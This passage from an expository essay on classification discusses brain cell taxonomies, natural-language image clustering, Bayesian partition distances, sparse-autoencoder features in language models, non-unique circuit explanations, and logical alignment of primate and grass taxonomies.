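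To build the upper levels, the team grouped the clusters. The algorithm has a resolution setting, and they tried five values from 0.1 to 8. They used the 48 groups from a setting of 0.2 as the first version of the classes, and the 240 groups from a setting of 8 as the first version of the subclasses. The team then merged and split groups by hand until they had 34 classes and 338 subclasses. They divided each subclass into supertypes with the same algorithm, and adjusted these by hand too.

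They also had to choose which genes to compare. They tried all 8,460 genes that helped distinguish clusters, then only the 534 of these that produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. They preferred the smaller set because its groups better matched what biologists already knew about where cells are and how they develop.

Yao and colleagues take the close match between cell types and their locations in the brain as strong support for their classification. Every subclass has its own pattern of locations. The match is good evidence that the groups are not arbitrary, but it is not fully independent, since the team used locations when they chose the genes and revised the groups. In another test, software tried to reassign cells to their original groups, with a median accuracy of 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. The subclasses are therefore easier to recognise,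 but a coarser scheme nearly always has this advantage.

None of this evidence supports requiring eight genes rather than seven or ten. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters may not be true cell types and that the scheme may need revision. They also found that the relationships between cells were too complex for one tree, so they added seven broader "neighbourhoods", some of which share members. Other researchers can at least choose whichever of the four levels suits their work, such as subclasses for studying a whole region or clusters for finding a rare type of neuron.

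### Sorting one collection by several criteria

A hierarchy cannot hold groupings that cut across each other. Photographs of people surfing and skateboarding, for example, can be sorted by activity, place or mood, and none of these groupings subdivides another. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called X-Cluster that finds such criteria and sorts the whole collection by each one.

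The system works on descriptions of the images, because no model could reliably compare thousands of images at once. It goes through these steps:

1. A model that can process images writes a caption for each one.
2. A language model reads all the captions and proposes criteria, such as location. It then merges duplicates and removes irrelevant suggestions.
3. For each criterion, the first model describes every image again, mentioning only what is relevant to that criterion.
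4. The language model gives each image a provisional label, organises the labels into a coarse, a middle and a fine list, and assigns the image to a group from each list.

A photograph of pad thai might belong to "Asian", "Southeast Asian" and "Thai" when grouped by cuisine, and to a different group when grouped by course.

To test the system, Liu and colleagues labelled two image collections by four criteria each. One contains everyday scenes, with 64 activities, 19 locations, 20 moods and 6 times of day. The other contains food, with 101 dishes, 15 cuisines, 5 courses and 4 diets. They also used four existing collections, including one of playing cards labelled by rank and suit. They matched the system's groups to the labelled groups as well as possible and calculated the proportion of images for which the two agreed.

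On 15 criteria from four of the collections, X-Cluster averaged 59.9%. CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, scored 58.1% even though the researchers gave it the criteria, the number of groups and their names. Across all six collections, X-Cluster averaged 61.8%. The best competing method scored 62.0%, but it was also given the criteria and the number of groups in advance. X-Cluster did best on playing cards (73.3%) and worst on food (48.1%). Its language model had only 8 billion parameters, so a newer one would probably do better.

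The scoring was generous in that the researchers counted, for each criterion, whichever of the system's three levels of detail agreed best with the labels. This is fair if a user can pick a level afterwards, but it means that the system did not find the right level itself. The test for finding criteria measured how many of the annotators' criteria the system proposed, with no penalty for extra ones, since there is no definite list of all the sensible ways to sort photographs. Hennig's warning about test data also applies here, because agreement with one set of labels shows only that the system can find groups like those.

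X-Cluster can be most useful when nobody knows in advance which criterion to ask for. Liu and colleagues had two image generators each make 100 portraits for each of nine occupations. Using X-Cluster, they found differences in gender and race, and also that one generator tended to give chief executives grey hair and the other dark hair. A researcher who had grouped the images only by gender would have missed the difference in hair colour. The system keeps all the groupings of the same images, so a researcher can also cross-tabulate them to check, for instance, whether the grey-haired executives are mostly men.

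### Probabilities for groupings, and distances between them

Another way to avoid choosing one partition is to give each partition a probability. Bayesian methods start with a prior probability for each partition and update it with the data, by the same rule as for rival theories. This requires a model of how groups produce data. Suppose the centres of groups follow a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10, and points scatter around the centre of their group with a standard deviation of 3. The six points then favour the two-group partition over the three-group one by 1.9 to 1. If these were the only candidates and began with equal probabilities, the two-group partition would now have a probability of 66% and the three-group one 34%. A program can use both in later calculations instead of discarding the less probable one.

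The probabilities depend heavily on the model. If points scatter around their centre with a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, the data favour three groups by more than 200 to 1. One can also treat the amount of scatter as unknown and average over it, but this requires a prior for the scatter. The Bayesian approach needs assumptions to determine how finely to group the data, but it makes them explicit and shows how much the result depends on them.

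Researchers who already have a classification can build it into the prior. *Centered Partition Process* (2019) describes a prior that gives partitions less probability the further they are from an initial guess. Someone grouping symptoms could use existing diagnoses as the initial guess, and strong evidence could still move the result away from them. The method requires a measure of how far apart two partitions are.

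A common measure is variation of information, which the statistician Marina Meilă introduced. It combines the mutual information of two partitions, I(*X*;*Y*), the quantity behind the efficiency curve for colour words, with the entropy of each. The entropy H(*X*) is the uncertainty in bits about which group of *X* a randomly chosen item belongs to. The distance is

VI(*X*, *Y*) = H(*X*) + H(*Y*) − 2 I(*X*;*Y*).

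For the six points, let *X* be the partition into three groups and *Y* the partition into two. The groups of *X* are equally large, so

H(*X*) = log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

The groups of *Y* contain four points and two, so

H(*Y*) = −(4/6) log₂(4/6) − (2/6) log₂(2/6) ≈ 0.918 bits.

Because *X* refines *Y*, anyone who knows a point's group in *X* also knows its group in *Y*. The mutual information is therefore all of H(*Y*), and

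VI(*X*, *Y*) ≈ 1.585 + 0.918 − 2 × 0.918 ≈ 0.67 bits.

Someone who knows only the two-group partition needs no more information to place 20 and 21 in their pair. They need one more bit for each of the other four points to know which pair it belongs to, so the average over all six points is 4/6, or about 0.67 bits.

According to *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (2009), variation of information is zero only for identical partitions and is at most log *n* for *n* items. For six points the maximum is 2.58 bits, so the two partitions are fairly close. The partition into {0, 4, 20} and {1, 5, 21}, which splits every pair, is the maximum distance from the three-group partition. According to *A survey on Bayesian inference for Gaussian mixture model* (2021), variation of information also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two partitions is never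 greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

We can use this distance to summarise a set of probable partitions by choosing the one with the smallest expected distance from the truth, since we cannot average partitions like numbers. In the example with probabilities of 66% and 34%, choosing two groups gives an expected distance of 0.34 × 0.67 ≈ 0.23 bits, and choosing three gives 0.44. Wade and Ghahramani's *Bayesian cluster analysis* (2015) pairs such an estimate with a credible ball, which contains all partitions within a certain distance of the estimate and has, say, 95% of the probability. Here the ball around the two-group partition would need a radius of 0.67 bits to reach 95%, so it would include the three-group partition and show readers that the finer grouping remains a serious possibility.

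A single distance does not show whether one partition can be recovered from the other. *On Clustering on Graphs with Multiple Edge Types* (2011) repeats Meilă's explanation that the distance has two parts, the information about *X* that one lacks when one knows *Y*, and the reverse. For the six points, the first part is 0.67 and the second is 0 because *X* refines *Y*. When neither partition refines the other, both parts are positive.

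A large distance between two partitions also does not mean that either is bad. Bridge players need to group the 52 cards in a pack both by suit and by rank. Knowing a card's suit gives no information about its rank, so the distance between these partitions is log₂ 13 + log₂ 4 ≈ 5.70 bits, the maximum for 52 items.

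## Features inside language models

The internal state of a language model has many properties at once, since the word it has just read may be both a surname and the start of a quotation. Researchers who want to know which concepts a model uses therefore look for a list of features, several of which can be present together, rather than sorting its states into groups. This search is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

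Each layer of a language model represents each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called activations. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 numbers. Many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, although researchers at first hoped that each would respond to only one. A common explanation is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the 768-dimensional space of activations rather than to a single neuron, which would let a model represent more concepts than it has neurons.

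To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network with two parts. An encoder turns the activations *x* into a list *f*, which gives the activity of each feature, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)
*x̂* = *W*ᵈ*f* + *b*ᵈ.

The function σ sets most of the entries in *f* to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix *W*ᵈ is the direction of one feature, so *x̂* is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices and both constants to minimise

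‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows as more features become active or as their activity increases. The number λ sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity, much as β did for colour vocabularies. A popular variant, TopK, has no separate penalty and keeps only the *k* most active features. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary (the list of features) before training. Afterwards they interpret each feature by examining the texts in which it is active.

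### Coloured shapes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger dictionary might have nine, one for each combination.

Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activations for a blue square are the sum of the blue direction and the square direction. If the direction for "blue square" is also scaled to length 1, its activity must be √2 to rebuild those activations.

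| | Six features | Nine features |
|---|---|---|
| Active for a blue square | "Blue" and "square" | "Blue square" |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Number of active features | 2 | 1 |
| Total activity | 2 | 1.41 |
| Features to switch off to remove blue | 1 | 3 |

The nine features get a lower penalty whether it counts active features or adds up their activity, so training will tend to produce them when the dictionary has room. This preference comes from the penalty, since colour and shape are separate in the imagined network itself.

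Each dictionary can express whatever the other can, as with points and lines. "Blue" means that one of the three blue combinations is active, and "blue square" means that both "blue" and "square" are active. But the dictionaries would differ on new cases. If the training data had contained no green triangles, the larger dictionary would have no feature for them, while the smaller one could still describe them as green and triangular.

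### Looking for canonical units

Some researchers have hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves out nothing that the network represents) and atomic (none of its units divides into simpler ones). A network with canonical units would be a good case for realism about kinds.

To test for completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, a method they call stitching. If an added feature improves the reconstruction, it supplies information the smaller dictionary was missing, and if it makes the reconstruction worse, it duplicates information already there.

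In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure". On texts where this feature is active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. So smaller dictionaries leave some things out, rather than just describing everything more coarsely. The error kept falling with size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, with no sign that any of them was complete.

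Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Some of their features refine those of a smaller dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded words. But others resemble several features of the smaller dictionary at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

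These parts are informative. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts only partly reconstruct the original features. Some parts also look more like associations than components. For example, the feature for the Android operating system split into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. And since the second autoencoder is also trained to produce sparse descriptions, its own features may not be atomic.

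Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is close to Hennig's advice about clusters.

### Changing only the random seed

Researchers at least choose the size of a sparse autoencoder deliberately. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the size, the network and the data the same, and changed only the random numbers used to start training.

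Features have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to match those in one dictionary with those in the other. They used an algorithm that finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran it once on the encoders and once on the decoders. A feature counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This standard is strict because random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

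Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features are easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder might never have found the court-citation feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space of activations, not a complete list of the features the model actually uses.

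### Unstable features in a stable region

A study with more seeds had less discouraging results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared when the seed changed. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about a tenth reappeared in 5% or fewer.

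Stable features, those that reappear, contribute most to reconstructing a model's activations and preserving its predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features and measured how well the rest could rebuild the activations and how well GPT-2 then predicted the next word. They deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Deleting the unstable features still made little difference, while deleting the stable ones did much more damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features, which more often responded to whole phrases or grammatical constructions.

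Unstable features can still describe real structure in a network. Suppose a network uses every part of a plane. One dictionary might describe the plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another might use the same directions rotated by 60 degrees. Either set can represent any point in the plane as a positive combination of two neighbouring directions. But each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a similarity of only 0.5, so no feature would count as shared even though both dictionaries describe the same plane.

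Gerasimov and colleagues checked this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in one plane. The other 80 reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about one time in four. In GPT-2, the unstable features of one dictionary covered nearly the same space as those of another. This space is much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension around 60% of the full 768, so two such spaces would overlap a good deal by chance. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one dictionary also did about as well on another, which is better evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature arises in this way.

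They also offer a practical way to keep the features common to many runs. They pooled the features from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

Reproducibility is also a useful check on interpretation. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, but few features reappeared when the autoencoders were retrained.

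### Why 30% and 0.75 are hard to compare

Both figures estimate how much of one dictionary has a match in another, but almost everything else about them differs.

| | The 30% figure | The 0.75 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-2 |
| Source of the activations | A feedforward network inside one layer | The main stream of information between layers |
| Features per dictionary | 131,000 | 16,384 |
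| What must match | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Pairing | One to one | Several features may share a partner |

Dictionary size probably accounts for part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries for the same model have less in common. The last row matters little, because Gerasimov and colleagues also tried one-to-one pairing and got nearly the same set of matched features.

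The share of features that two dictionaries have in common can depend heavily on how strictly one defines a match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with one trained on 500 million. Pairing features by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of them, but only 2% also had similarities above 0.7. For a dictionary trained on 50 million tokens, these figures rose to 83% and 29%. Its reconstruction error was already close to that of the largest run, so a low error does not mean that a dictionary's features are reproducible.

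Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, urge researchers to make consistency a priority and report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on language-model activations. This third measure is an average similarity between paired features, not a share of features. If half the pairs had a similarity of 1 and half had 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half the features would pass a threshold of 0.7.

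Researchers can also get more stable features by changing the method. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, an older kind of autoencoder that penalises total activity produced fewer than 1% unstable features, compared with about 10% for TopK. But it accounted for 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Using stability alone to decide which features are real would therefore favour the less accurate description.

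### Concepts that lie on curves

Two replies from 2026 try to explain the instability or remove it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, question the assumption that each concept has its own direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, with neighbouring days next to each other. Years, temperatures and colours also form smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from one value to another, such as Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly.

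An autoencoder can describe such a circle in several ways. A small, fixed group of features may span the plane that contains it, with different activities for different days. Or each feature may cover only part of the circle, such as a single day. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mostly use many overlapping features, an intermediate case they call dilution. Among the features for calendar years, some respond to the last digit, and so become active every ten years, while others respond to the decade.

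A circle can be divided in many ways, so different seeds may yield different but equally valid features. The circle and the order of the days around it would be the same in each dictionary, but the boundaries between features would be arbitrary. This is a plausible account of seed dependence, and Gerasimov and colleagues' plane is a simple case of it. It is still partly an inference, because Bhalla and colleagues' main experiments compare types of autoencoder, not seeds.

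Bhalla and colleagues suggest interpreting groups of features instead of single ones. They find the groups with the Ising model, which Kruis and Maris applied to symptoms. Features that span a curve together tend to be active at the same time and have positive couplings, while features that each cover part of it exclude each other and have negative couplings. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a previously unidentified group for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method a workaround because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

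### Conditions for identifiable features

The other reply is to find out when training must lead to the same features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if any two training runs with unlimited data would yield almost the same feature directions and activations, ignoring differences in the order of the features and the sign of each direction.

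Nelson and colleagues prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders with the same dictionary of directions can rebuild the activations equally well while sometimes activating different features. For example, if a dictionary had six directions in a plane, 60 degrees apart, one encoder could describe a point with two neighbouring directions and another could describe the same point with two that are further apart.

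They then prove that features are nearly identifiable under certain conditions. The reconstruction error must be low, the features active for any two inputs must, taken together, be close to perpendicular, and the data must contain enough variety. For example, if every blue thing in the data were square and every square thing blue, no method could tell the two features apart.

Nelson and colleagues redesigned the autoencoder to meet these conditions. Their changes allow negative activities, penalise features that are active together but not close to perpendicular, and let the encoder work in several steps. On artificial data made from 4,096 known directions, the average similarity between paired features from different runs rose from 0.61 to 0.999. On activations from Pythia 160M, it fell from 0.81 to 0.80, although the reconstruction improved. A version that only added negative activities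 reached 0.87 on the same activations. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is that training does not reach the best solution. But real activations, unlike the artificial data, may not come from a fixed list of directions, in which case better training may not help.

Their definition also applies to dictionaries of one size at a time. Training a dictionary with six features might always produce the colours and shapes, and training one with nine might always produce the combinations. Both results would be reproducible, and researchers would still have to choose between them.

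### Several circuits and algorithms for one network

Researchers who agreed on the features would still have to explain how a network uses them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for complete explanations of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

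The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in all. When they instead started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might carry them out, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In these matches, changing a step of the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons.

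One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose, for example, that its activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count values above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we count only values above 0.7, it computes AND. The conflict would disappear if we allowed three levels, because the neuron would then count the inputs that are 1. So some of the 45,000 interpretations may conflict only because each gate has to be on or off. Others differ in which neurons perform a given step, and allowing more levels would not resolve that difference.

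The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They compare this to contrastive underdetermination in science and suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if people only need to predict or control the network.

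XOR has only four possible inputs, so it provides little evidence for ruling out explanations. But language models can also leave more than one explanation open. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the existence of two circuits that both preserve a model's accuracy on a task but share few connections. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied two-step questions. To name Scar, for example, a model first had to work out that the main character of The Lion King is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. In 28 of 32 cases across three models, this made the model favour the intermediate answer, such as Simba.

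Changing the answer rarely required all 12 neurons. Yavuz tested every subset, and in 17 of the 28 cases found two that shared no neurons but were each enough to change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between less and more confident cases after looking at some of the data, so the link with confidence needs to be tested on new data.

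The type of intervention also matters. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. The answer depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. Removing a neuron's contribution, like lowering total cholesterol, is an ambiguous manipulation until someone specifies the method.

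### When two interpretations count as the same

Some of these explanations may differ only in notation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if exactly the same networks implement them. Similarly, two theories are logically equivalent if they are true in exactly the same structures. Under the paper's rule, reading a neuron as OR and reading it as AND are different interpretations if some other network implements only one of them.

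Nobody can list every network that implements an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva use a test based on samples. They make variants of two models by altering parts that play no role in the task, which should leave each model's interpretation unchanged. In each round, they check whether the first model's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the second model, then repeat the check with the models reversed. In 100 rounds, which give 200 answers, about half the answers should be yes if the models share an interpretation, and nearly all should be yes if they do not. The score, called congruity, is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

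The test was tried on six hand-built networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list in different ways and two use counting. With 100 variants of each network, the test distinguished all six. Its average score was 0.43 for pairs of different sorting methods, but only 0.01 for a sorting method paired with a counting method.

The test can also separate language models that behave alike. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. Such differences are in the networks themselves, not in how researchers choose to describe them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a similar example with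 30 small networks that all solve a task perfectly. Ten of them need two units to carry the quantity that the task depends on, nineteen need three, and one needs four.

Equivalence still depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. Every network that gives the same answers implements an interpretation that specifies only the inputs and outputs, but only one network implements an interpretation that specifies every weight. Sun and Toneva argue that a useful definition of equivalence has to fix a level of detail between these extremes. The four sorting methods are different algorithms at the level they chose, but someone who only wants to know whether a network sorts or counts can treat them as one.

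## Two primate classifications kept side by side in one system

People who combine biological records also have to decide when two descriptions count as the same, and names can mislead them. The 2005 edition of *Mammal Species of the World*, a standard reference list, divides the lemurs that the 1993 edition calls *Microcebus murinus* into three species, only one of which keeps the name. For *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned*, Franz, Pier and colleagues (2016) searched for the name in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a large database of specimens and sightings, and found about 540 records from 1883 to 2011. A map of these records might show one widespread species or a mixture of three, depending on what the name means in each record.

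The rules of naming allow a species name to stay the same even when the group it stands for changes greatly. Biologists attach each name to a single preserved specimen, called the type. The species that contains the type gets the name, wherever an author draws its boundary. If a species contains several types, it takes the oldest of their names.

Ornithologists agreed on a single list, AviList, but this solves the problem only until the list changes. Franz and colleagues instead kept both primate classifications and worked out how every group in one relates to every group in the other. The primatologist Colin Groves wrote the primate chapters of both editions, so any change in what a name means is a change in one expert's usage over 12 years.

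### Five ways to relate two groups

The method has four steps:

1. Label each name with its source, so that *Microcebus murinus* according to the 1993 edition and *Microcebus murinus* according to the 2005 edition are separate entries.
2. Store each classification whole, with every species under the genus, family and order that its author chose.
3. Have an expert state how some of the groups in one classification relate to groups in the other.
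4. Use a logic program to check that these statements are consistent and to infer the remaining relations.

The expert chooses from five relations. Two groups are congruent if they have exactly the same members. Otherwise, one may include the other, be included in it, overlap it (they share some members, but each also has members of its own) or exclude it. Exactly one of the five relations holds between any two groups that have members. Logicians call this system RCC-5, short for Region Connection Calculus, because it began as a way to reason about regions of space. An expert who is unsure can join several relations with "or".

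The 1993 edition lists *griseorufus* and *myoxinus* as alternative names for the mouse lemur *Microcebus murinus*, while the 2005 edition treats them as separate species. Franz and colleagues used the lists of alternative names in both editions to record that the 1993 *M. murinus* includes each of the three 2005 species.

The logic program also needs some general assumptions. Every group has at least one member, and groups directly under the same parent share no members. The most important assumption is coverage, which means a parent contains nothing except the members of its children.

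### A species that one list splits in two

Suppose a 1990 list divides a genus of voles into red and grey voles, and a 2010 list divides it into red, golden and grey voles. An expert states that the 2010 red and golden voles are each included in the 1990 red vole, and that the grey vole categories in the two lists are congruent.

No vole in the 1990 list is both red and grey, so the 2010 golden vole and the 1990 grey vole have no members in common. Relating the genera also requires coverage, meaning that every vole in a genus belongs to one of its listed species. The three species in the 2010 genus all lie inside the 1990 genus, so with coverage the whole 2010 genus does too. Without it, the 2010 genus might contain voles that belong to none of the three species, and nobody could tell whether the 1990 genus contained them too.

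This still leaves two possibilities. The 2010 red and golden voles may together make up the whole of the 1990 red vole, in which case the two genera are congruent. Or the 2010 author may have moved some of the old red voles to another genus, in which case the 1990 genus is larger. If the expert adds that the genera are congruent, every relation is settled:

| | Genus (1990) | Red vole (1990) | Grey vole (1990) |
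|---|---|---|---|
| Genus (2010) | Congruent (given) | Includes | Includes |
| Red vole (2010) | Included in | Included in (given) | Excludes |
| Golden vole (2010) | Included in | Included in (given) | Excludes |
| Grey vole (2010) | Included in | Excludes | Congruent (given) |

The expert gave four of the twelve relations, and the other eight follow from those. Someone can now relabel any 2010 record with its 1990 name. Relabelling a 1990 record of a red vole with its 2010 name requires further evidence, such as where the animal lived.

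### 317 groups against 483

The 1993 edition has 317 primate groups, from species up to the whole order, and the 2005 edition has 483. Pairing each group in one edition with each group in the other gives 483 × 317 = 153,111 pairs. Franz and colleagues supplied 402 relations, and a logic program inferred the rest without contradiction or ambiguity. Most of the results are unsurprising, because in 149,077 pairs the two groups have no members in common, like a species of gorilla and a species of lemur. Franz and colleagues also point out that the program adds no information, since the experts' input already implied everything it infers.

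The alignment is more useful for finding out which names kept their meaning. Franz and colleagues examined the 300 pairs of groups at the same rank that had the same name, the same members or both.

| Change between 1993 and 2005 | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same name, same group | 203 |
| Same name, narrower group | 62 |
| Same name, wider group | 13 |
| Same name, overlapping group | 3 |
| Different name, same group | 19 |

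Nearly a third of the names were therefore unreliable. Names were least reliable above the genus level, where only eight kept both their spelling and meaning.

These relations determine which records can be merged. If two groups are congruent, their records can be combined. If one includes the other, the narrower group's records can be added to the wider group's, but not the reverse. If they exclude each other, their records should stay separate. The HiTOP-to-ICD crosswalk for psychiatric diagnoses lacks such guidance.

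Overlapping groups cause the most trouble because their records can't simply be merged. In 1993 the monkey family Cebidae included the night monkeys and the spider monkeys, which have families of their own in the 2005 edition. The 2005 Cebidae includes the marmosets, which were in a different family in 1993. The software can divide these monkeys into three separate regions, for those that belong only to the 1993 family, only to the 2005 family, or to both. The full alignment has 49 pairs of overlapping groups.

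### What counts as a change

The alignment also depends on a decision about newly discovered animals. The 2005 edition has 143 more species than the 1993 edition. Franz and colleagues attribute 119 of these to new boundaries between already known animals, and 24 to specimens that Groves did not have in 1993. They excluded these 24 species from every 1993 group. Given coverage, the order Primates is therefore larger in the 2005 edition than in the 1993 edition.

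This result is odd, because Groves would surely have called one of the new mouse lemurs a primate if someone had shown it to him in 1993. That suggests the word "primate" meant the same thing in both years and biologists merely found more primates. Franz and colleagues accept that the two orders would be congruent if they were defined by features, such as the bones around the ear. They compared members instead because neither edition states the defining features of its larger groups. This choice noticeably affects the results, since 16 of the 22 overlaps above the level of genus involve the 1993 order Primates.

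Franz and colleagues do not claim that their 402 relations are objective. Other experts might read the same two books differently and produce another alignment. But the books rule out many readings. For example, nobody could reasonably argue that the primates in the 2005 book share no members with those in the 1993 book.

### Contradictions and multiple merges

The software, Euler/X, can also handle statements that conflict or leave the alignment ambiguous. It mainly uses answer set programming, in which a user writes down constraints and a solver finds every arrangement that satisfies them. The constraints contradict each other if the solver finds no arrangement, and the alignment is ambiguous if it finds several.

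*Euler/X* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2014) demonstrates both problems with two invented classifications of five groups each. In the older one, *D* is a species in the genus *A*. The expert states that *A* is congruent with or included in a newer genus, here called *N*, and that *D* includes *N*. Together, these statements would make the species *D* include its own genus, *A*. One of the solvers identifies "*D* includes *N*" as the statement to remove, and another displays the statements that conflict with it. Once the user deletes it, the remaining statements imply the opposite, that *N* includes *D*.

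Logic shows that the three statements cannot all be true, but the user has to judge which to give up, as Duhem's physicist does after a failed prediction. The choice is easy here because the expert probably wrote the relation backwards.

After the correction, seven merged classifications remain possible because the expert joined some relations with "or". Euler/X then displays a question about a pair of groups, such as whether one includes the other or only overlaps it. In the example, one answer reduces the seven merges to three. A user who does not know the answer can keep all seven and look up which relations hold in all of them. The software also measures how far apart two merges are by counting the relations on which they differ.

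Experts need these checks even on their own subject. In *Reasoning over Taxonomic Change*, Franz, Chen and colleagues (2014) aligned six classifications, published between 1936 and 2013, of a group of tropical weevils. The classifications contain 54 groups, each labelled with its source. For expert input, the team used 75 relations from the 2013 classification, which Franz had co-written. Several of the alignments still needed repair, because the published relations contradicted each other or left more than one merge possible.

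The weevil example also shows that coverage is sometimes the wrong assumption. The 2006 classification included only a sample of the known species. Under coverage, its genus would contain only that sample and so be narrower than the genus in a fuller classification, even if both authors meant the same weevils. Users of Euler/X can therefore switch off coverage for particular groups.

### Eleven classifications of one group of grasses

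Names are less reliable over longer periods. *Names Are Not Good Enough*, by Franz, Chen and colleagues, compares 11 classifications, published between 1889 and 2015, of some closely related *Andropogon* grasses in the eastern United States. The classifications give the whole group the same outer boundary but divide it differently. All 11 use the name *Andropogon virginicus*, which has six different meanings across them.

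Of the 36 names in the study, 32 had only one meaning, but 31 of those referred to a group that also had other names. The one exception appeared in just one classification, from 1979. Half of the 36 names appeared in only one classification, so their meanings could not have changed between classifications.

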